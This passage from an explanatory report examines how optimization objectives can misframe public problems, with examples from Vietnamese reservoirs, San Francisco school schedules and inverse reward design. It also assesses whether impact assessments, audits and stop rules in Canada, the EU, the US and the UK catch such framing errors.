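| Average and stability | As in the row above, plus how much power varied from year to year | Flood protection got worse by less, but the policies with the steadiest power lost a lot of average output |

Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted cautious policies, especially on floods, and the worst-case framing was meant to provide them. It used a penalty that grew with the fourth power of the water level once the river passed 11.25 metres. Surprisingly, the policies from this framing (first row) kept the reservoirs fullest, which is good for electricity but bad for flood protection.

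The worst-case framing was flawed because it compared damage averaged over 20 years, so dry years could offset a catastrophic one. Suppose one policy causes 5 units of flood damage every year, and another causes none for 19 years and 100 units in the twentieth. Both average 5 units a year, but only the second involves a disaster. The worst-1-per-cent framing instead used the highest water level in each year, which dry years can't offset.

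The comparison also showed a conflict between two kinds of flood protection. To lower the highest floods, the reservoirs have to release water earlier, which keeps the water in Hanoi moderately high for longer and prolongs the pressure on the dikes. A single damage figure combines these two risks.

A planner with only the worst-case framing would have had little warning of the error, because the policies it produced would have seemed acceptable. Automatic checks would probably have passed the formulation too, since the mathematics matched what its writers intended. Consultation had not prevented the error either, as a Vietnamese flood-control committee had suggested the damage formula. Quinn and colleagues conclude that talking to stakeholders is important but cannot show in advance which formula will best represent their wishes.

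This is a controlled comparison of framings, because every policy faced the same simulated rivers. It doesn't test whether officials who see four framings make better decisions than officials who see one. It also took about 2.1 million hours of computing, though a small problem like the van's timetable would need very little.

A more basic limit is that rival framings can all leave out the same thing. All four versions included the same reservoirs and the same three purposes, assumed that the climate would not change, and could not recommend higher dikes. In the van example, comparing a plan based on loans with one based on visits would reveal little if both kept the van at the shopping centre. A version that counts readers with no other library would reveal the problem at once, but only if somebody thought to add it.

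### Check boxes in San Francisco

After families' protests led Boston to abandon its school timetable, two of the timetable's designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried a different approach in San Francisco. They and Zhen Lian describe it in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Management Science, 2025). A 2019 California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. In December 2020 the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) asked for help with its 133 schools, which had started at as many as 18 different times before the pandemic.

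In Boston, producing a timetable took about 30 minutes. For San Francisco, the team used a much simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut this to tens of seconds. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, the software first narrowed an enormous number of possible timetables to a few thousand that fit the transport budget. Officials then ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to add conditions, and the spreadsheet returned the best timetables that met them. If officials disliked the result, they could change the boxes.

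Delarue told the school that the team was looking for timetables that were "good enough", not necessarily the best. In the terms of the library van example, the team accepted some optimization shortfall to reduce the framing loss. A timetable that costs slightly more in buses may still be better overall if it lets officials account for things the bus model leaves out. One of these was the need to align the finishing times of nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together.

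The new times took effect in August 2021, except at three schools, which moved a year later. Every school was to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve three schools. Of the 127 schools listed in the district's announcement (SFUSD, 2021), 48 kept their old times and 15 moved by an hour or more. So about 62 per cent changed times, compared with 85 per cent under Boston's plan.

SFUSD expected to save about $3 million a year, and the researchers later put the saving at more than $5 million. Any timetable with three well-spaced start times would probably have saved some of this money. Boston already had three start times, so it had less to gain from that change.

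Most elementary school families and staff who answered a 2022 survey approved of the new times. The paper's abstract gives the number of parents and staff as about 27,000. In *Surprise?* (2023), a Georgia Tech student poster that analyzes 6,304 responses, satisfaction averaged 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5 but varied between groups. The average was 4.09 for parents who got their first choice of start time, 2.73 for those who got their second, and 1.84 for those who got their third. It was 3.41 for Asian respondents and 2.98 for African American respondents.

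Satisfaction also fell by about 0.03 points for each minute that a school's start moved later. At that rate, a school whose start moved 50 minutes later would score about 1.5 points lower. Schools' response rates ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 50 per cent, and satisfaction was slightly lower where more people answered. Correcting for the uneven response rates raised average satisfaction by only 0.04 points.

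The survey asked about elementary and K–8 schools, which teach children up to about 14, so it provides little evidence about high school students. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, states that the redesign improved teenagers' sleep and well-being but gives no measurements of either. The medical evidence for later starts makes the claim plausible, but the survey can't support it.

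It is also unclear how much the check boxes contributed to the plan's survival, because there was no comparison district. San Francisco's schools had to comply with the law and had not used their usual timetables for over a year, and Boston's plan had neither advantage. The project does show that a large district can use an optimizer this way and keep the result, since SFUSD's 2025–26 timetable still used the three start times.

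Whoever ticks the boxes decides which burdens count, and the paper describes the method's users as policymakers. Good results elsewhere would not remove this weakness. SFUSD (2022) asked families which of the three times they preferred only after the new times had been in force for most of a school year, when their answers could influence later changes but not the original choice.

### Steering by conversation

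A spreadsheet works when officials already know which boxes they need. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested whether a language model could draw out people's wishes as they go along. They simplified the San Francisco problem to ten schools and three start times, which still allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 timetables. One language model worked with an optimizer to propose timetables. Another played a principal, parent or official, using a hidden formula for how much that person valued each timetable.

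The optimizing model found the simulated person's best timetable 17 per cent of the time with a single exchange, even when the person tried to explain everything at the start, and 65 per cent of the time with a conversation. People may not think to state a preference until they see a proposal that conflicts with it. A school principal, for example, might first ask for manageable bus costs and mention that families dread an earlier start only after seeing a timetable that includes one.

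This direct comparison is based on nearly 3,500 conversations, but the people in them were simulated. Prenzel and Ringwelski tested interactive scheduling tools on 35 real people over 105 hours, and report that the tools made schedules better and more practical. Neither study examines whether the user wants the right thing. The simulated principal's hidden formula is treated as correct by definition, but a timetable that suits one principal perfectly may be bad for the district.

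### Treating the objective as evidence

A designer can also build software that doesn't take its objective literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2017, called inverse reward design. It treats the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. If V is the stated objective and U is a possible true aim, Bayes' rule gives

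P(U | V) ∝ P(V | U) × P(U)

P(U) is how likely the aim U seemed beforehand. P(V | U) is the chance that a designer with that aim would have written V. It is high if pursuing V would have worked well, judged by U, in the situations the designer was thinking about.

Suppose the library council wrote "maximize loans" while thinking only of village stops, where no borrower has another library. The software considers three possible aims and starts by treating them as equally likely:

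- lend as many books as possible to anyone
- reach as many readers with no other library as possible
- drive as few miles as possible

In the villages, more loans would serve either of the first two aims, so suppose a council with either aim would write this objective 90 per cent of the time. A council that wanted to save miles would write it only by mistake, say 10 per cent of the time. The first two aims then each have a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47 per cent, and the third has about 5 per cent. The stated objective is good evidence against the third aim but doesn't show which of the other two is more likely, since they never conflicted in the villages.

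Now the shopping centre offers the van a space. The table uses the same three plans and invented figures as before. For each of the two likely aims, it shows each plan's value as a share of the best plan's value.

| Plan for the van | If the aim is loans to anyone | If the aim is readers with no other library | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages and care homes | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Shopping centre | 100% | 20% | 20% |
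| A mixture of the two | 78% | 60% | 60% |

Software that maximized the stated objective would choose the shopping centre. A cautious program would choose the plan whose worse case is best, which is the mixture. If the council really cares about readers with no other library, the mixture cuts the loss from 80 readers to 40. The program could do better by asking the council whether loans at the shopping centre should count.

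Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grid worlds, comparing software that treated its objective as evidence of what its designer wanted with software that followed the objective literally. When they encountered a dangerous type of terrain that the designer had not considered, the first entered it far less often. The test was controlled, but a grid world is much simpler than a council or a hospital.

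In later work on a related idea, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues in 2025 trained an assistant, AssistanceZero, to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build. The assistant had to infer the goal from what each person did. In an experiment with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. However, the players knew what they wanted and could see whether they were getting it.

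Inverse reward design also depends on the list of possible aims. If nobody had listed the aim of serving readers with no other library, the software would have given 90 per cent probability to the aim of lending books to anyone and sent the van to the shopping centre. But if the list is very long, almost any plan looks terrible under some far-fetched aim, and a program that tries to avoid bad results under every aim may recommend doing nothing.

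Correctly inferring what the people in charge want helps only if their goals are worth pursuing. Robodebt's managers judged success by completed reviews and savings, so software that inferred those goals perfectly could have kept raising false debts.

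## Do impact assessments, audits and laws catch framing errors?

When the people running a project want the wrong thing, or don't notice that they have asked for it, somebody else has to question the objective. Several governments now expect public bodies to assess AI systems before using them, which is a good time to ask whether the objective is right. Whether anyone asks depends largely on what officials have to write down. The library van's timetable would pass any check that it maximizes loans, so an assessment would reveal the framing error only if it required the council to justify counting loans.

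### What officials have to justify

Since 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they must publish the final results before a system goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels.

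The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes the question "Have alternative non-automated processes been considered?" Only a department that answers yes must explain why it preferred automation. The next question is "What would be the consequence of not deploying the system?" All five specific answers are drawbacks, such as high costs or slow service, so an official who thinks the public would lose little has to choose "other" and write that in.

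Departments must also describe the client needs the system will address and how they identified those needs. A careful answer could expose a framing error. In the section on the algorithm, however, they must explain why they chose the model, but not why they chose its target variable. The maker of the American health algorithm could have answered truthfully that its model predicted costs well. Another question covers proxies, but only whether the input data could stand in for protected characteristics such as race.

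In the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain organizations first use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, but exempts systems for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things the organization must describe: how it will use the system, when and how often, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs.

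The first element refers to using the system "in line with its intended purpose", and none of the six elements requires a justification of that purpose. A hospital that noticed the risk might list the neglect of sick patients with low bills as a possible harm, but it would not have to consider a different target.

Article 27 does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which Article 27 covers, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint from before the postponement, noted that the EU's AI Office had not yet produced the questionnaire that organizations are supposed to fill in.

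American federal agencies follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's 2025 memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to document that they were following its minimum practices.

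Before using such a system, an agency must state its purpose and expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". This requirement is stronger than the Canadian question because the agency can't skip the comparison by answering no. But the agency chooses the measure. If the library council compared its new timetable with the old one by counting loans, the new one would look much better. OMB also wants agencies to update their assessments using "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes", but this doesn't rule out framing errors such as targeting a patient's medical bill, which is also a real-world outcome.

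The memo also has gaps. Its definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so a scheme like Robodebt could fall outside it. It exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices. It normally counts AI used to control health-insurance costs as high-impact, and that may well include the software in Medicare's prior-authorization pilot. Even then, the agency would assess the software, but the framing error is in the formula for paying the companies.

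British central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The government announced this requirement in 2024, and *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (UK government, 2025) describes its extension across government. The record has a field called "Alternatives considered", which the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (UK government, 2023) illustrates with a fictional council that uses software to allocate school places. The council explains why it rejected its old spreadsheets and mentions that it discussed different sets of admissions criteria with schools and parents' representatives. A real record this detailed would come fairly close to justifying the tool's objective, but a department could also fill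 the field with a list of rival software packages.

The most probing questions are in a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its "Map" function covers the work an organization does before it commits to a system. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), this work should inform "an initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

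The accompanying playbook, NIST's *Map*, suggests identifying "non-AI or non-technology alternatives that will lead to more trustworthy outcomes" and documenting the "constructs and proxy targets" behind the data, meaning the concepts an organization cares about and its proxies for them. It also warns that teams may pick data because they are available rather than suitable, as happened at CarCorp. This advice is voluntary. NIST is revising the framework after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those instructions, reported in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), do not concern the choice of objective.

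### What completed assessments contain

Canada has the longest record, but it is small. *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), by the research group World Privacy Forum, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the requirement began. Nearly half concerned the immigration department.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines one completed Canadian assessment, for a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. It finds little discussion of why the tool might have undesirable effects, and notes that the questions about training data covered only the general type of data. One assessment can't represent all 22, but this one illustrates how officials can describe a possible harm without tracing it to the objective, which leaves them with no reason to change the objective.

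In November 2025 Canada also published a register of 409 federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed every entry and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, to make government more efficient. The register's fields include each system's capabilities, data sources and results, but Das and colleagues mention none for rejected alternatives. They argue that the register presents AI as reliable tooling when it should present decisions that people can contest. Many of the systems make no decisions about the public and some are still in development, so the total of 409 does not mean that departments failed to publish hundreds of assessments.

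No study seems to have counted how many assessments or records discuss a different objective or the option of not building the system. The published documents would be a poor basis for such a count. British departments do not have to publish records of tools they abandon before a pilot, so projects stopped early because someone questioned them will be missing. Canadian departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when the objective is much harder to change, and they are told to publish the later version.

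The EU has no completed Article 27 assessments to study. The closest substitute is a Dutch pilot of a similar assessment (Government of the Netherlands, 2024). One recommendation from the pilot was to streamline the work when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Article 27 also lets organizations rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. Both measures would save effort, but they could spread a framing error from one town to another. For example, a timetable that suits a town where everybody lives near a library may be wrong for a neighbouring town where many people don't.

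### What an auditor needs

An outside auditor can find a framing error only with data on the outcome people care about. Suppose a housing association has software that decides which older tenants get a weekly visit. It has no measure of need, so it predicts how often each tenant will phone the office. These invented figures are for two groups of tenants with the same score:

| | Good hearing | Poor hearing |
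|---|---|---|
| Predicted calls per tenant | 6 | 6 |
| Actual calls per tenant | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Falls at home per 100 tenants | 10 | 25 |

An auditor with only the first two rows would report that the software was accurate and treated both groups alike. The third row shows that tenants with poor hearing are in more danger than their scores indicate, probably because they avoid the phone. The audit of the American health algorithm worked the same way, because the researchers had laboratory results as well as bills.

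The auditor can make this comparison without the source code. Under OMB's rules, an agency that can't see inside a supplier's system may test it by sending it queries and observing the outputs. The agency can then find a gap between scores and outcomes, provided it can match each score to what happened to the person. The code and the objective function help explain the gap. Matching can be the harder part, because the housing association has the scores while the records of falls are held by a hospital.

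Auditors also need outcomes for the people the system passed over, whom the agency may never have followed up. A random sample can provide them. If the association visits 50 randomly chosen tenants whom the software rejected and finds none in serious need, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 6 per cent of all rejected tenants are in serious need. If the software rejected 2,000 tenants, that limit is nearly 120 people. A sample of 300 with no serious cases would lower it to about 1 per cent, or 20 people.

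Even good outcome data would leave some framing errors hidden. The data might show that the visits reach the wrong tenants, but the association would have to test handrails to learn whether they would prevent more falls than the visits do.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The same outcome needs to be measured after launch and compared with its level before launch. OMB requires continued monitoring of high-impact AI, including for violations of civil rights, but much of its wording concerns the software's performance and security. The fictional British council has its supplier check regularly that the model "satisfies its objectives", which doesn't test whether the objectives are right. The council also counts successful appeals. But it expects appeals to succeed only when it has applied the admissions criteria incorrectly, so a parent who thinks the criteria are wrong will probably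 lose. A low number of successful appeals is not evidence that the criteria are good.

Monitoring does little unless somebody has decided which result would end the project. Before launch, the library council could agree to restore the old timetable if the van reaches fewer than 50 readers a week who have no other library, however many books it lends. In the earlier example, the shopping-centre plan would fail this test with 20 such readers, and the mixed plan would pass with 60. Writing the rule might even expose the error before launch, because the council would have to decide how to count those readers.

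A rule of this kind is easier to agree on before anyone's reputation depends on the system. It needs to set a date, name a person with the authority to act, and specify what would replace the system. Canada's form includes a question on whether a non-automated alternative is available during a long outage. The same fallback would make it easier to stop a system that works as designed but does harm.

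Frequent checks on noisy data can also stop a good system by accident. If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. The council could check less often, or require a worse result before acting. Some outcomes arrive too late for such a rule. The people running Britain's liver scheme can't wait thirty years to count the life-years it has gained, so they would have to rely on earlier signs, such as how long younger patients wait for an offer.

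NIST suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which an organization will not deploy a system or will retire it early. OMB tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with its minimum practices, and to plan how to discontinue it if it performs badly. Neither requires an agency to name, before launch, the real-world result that would show the system had failed in its purpose. Choosing the right result matters as much as having a rule, since Robodebt would have passed a rule based on the number of completed reviews.

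### The case against more paperwork

Governments have required other kinds of impact assessment for decades, but officials often carry them out minimally, according to the Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments*. Studies of regulatory assessments in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK found that officials tended to start late. The OECD found the same in the Netherlands, which left little room to consider alternatives. Das and colleagues fear that AI registers could likewise become a "performative compliance exercise".

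The people who fill in the form usually want the project to go ahead, and a form can't make them answer candidly. Canada's assessment includes a question about whether a project needs new legal authority, but planners can give the wrong answer, as Robodebt's did when they told Cabinet that their project needed none. A long form can also give the important question little weight. In Canada's scoring, the ten questions on the project, including the reasons for automation, contribute at most 22 of the 169 risk points, compared with 55 for the questions on data. Officials who don't know an answer are told to pick the option with the lowest score, which can make a system look safer.

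Organizations may also fail to use good evidence. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California. They think the most important issue is how organizations respond to an assessment's evidence. An assessment that nobody has to act on takes time and may reassure people without good reason.

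These objections are stronger against long forms completed late than against asking about the objective early. Most British teams need only three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. A department could cut many of the routine questions and still require a page that states the aim, the quantity the system optimizes, the best alternative and why the department rejected it, and the result that would end the project. The World Privacy Forum found that assessments were better when people from several disciplines worked on them, which suggests that assessments can be improved.

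Such a page would be useful even if it stopped nobody at the time, because it would record what the organization originally wanted, as Louisville's form did. Whether it would also prevent framing errors is unknown, because nobody appears to have compared similar projects with and without one. A government could find out by introducing the requirement in some departments a year before others.
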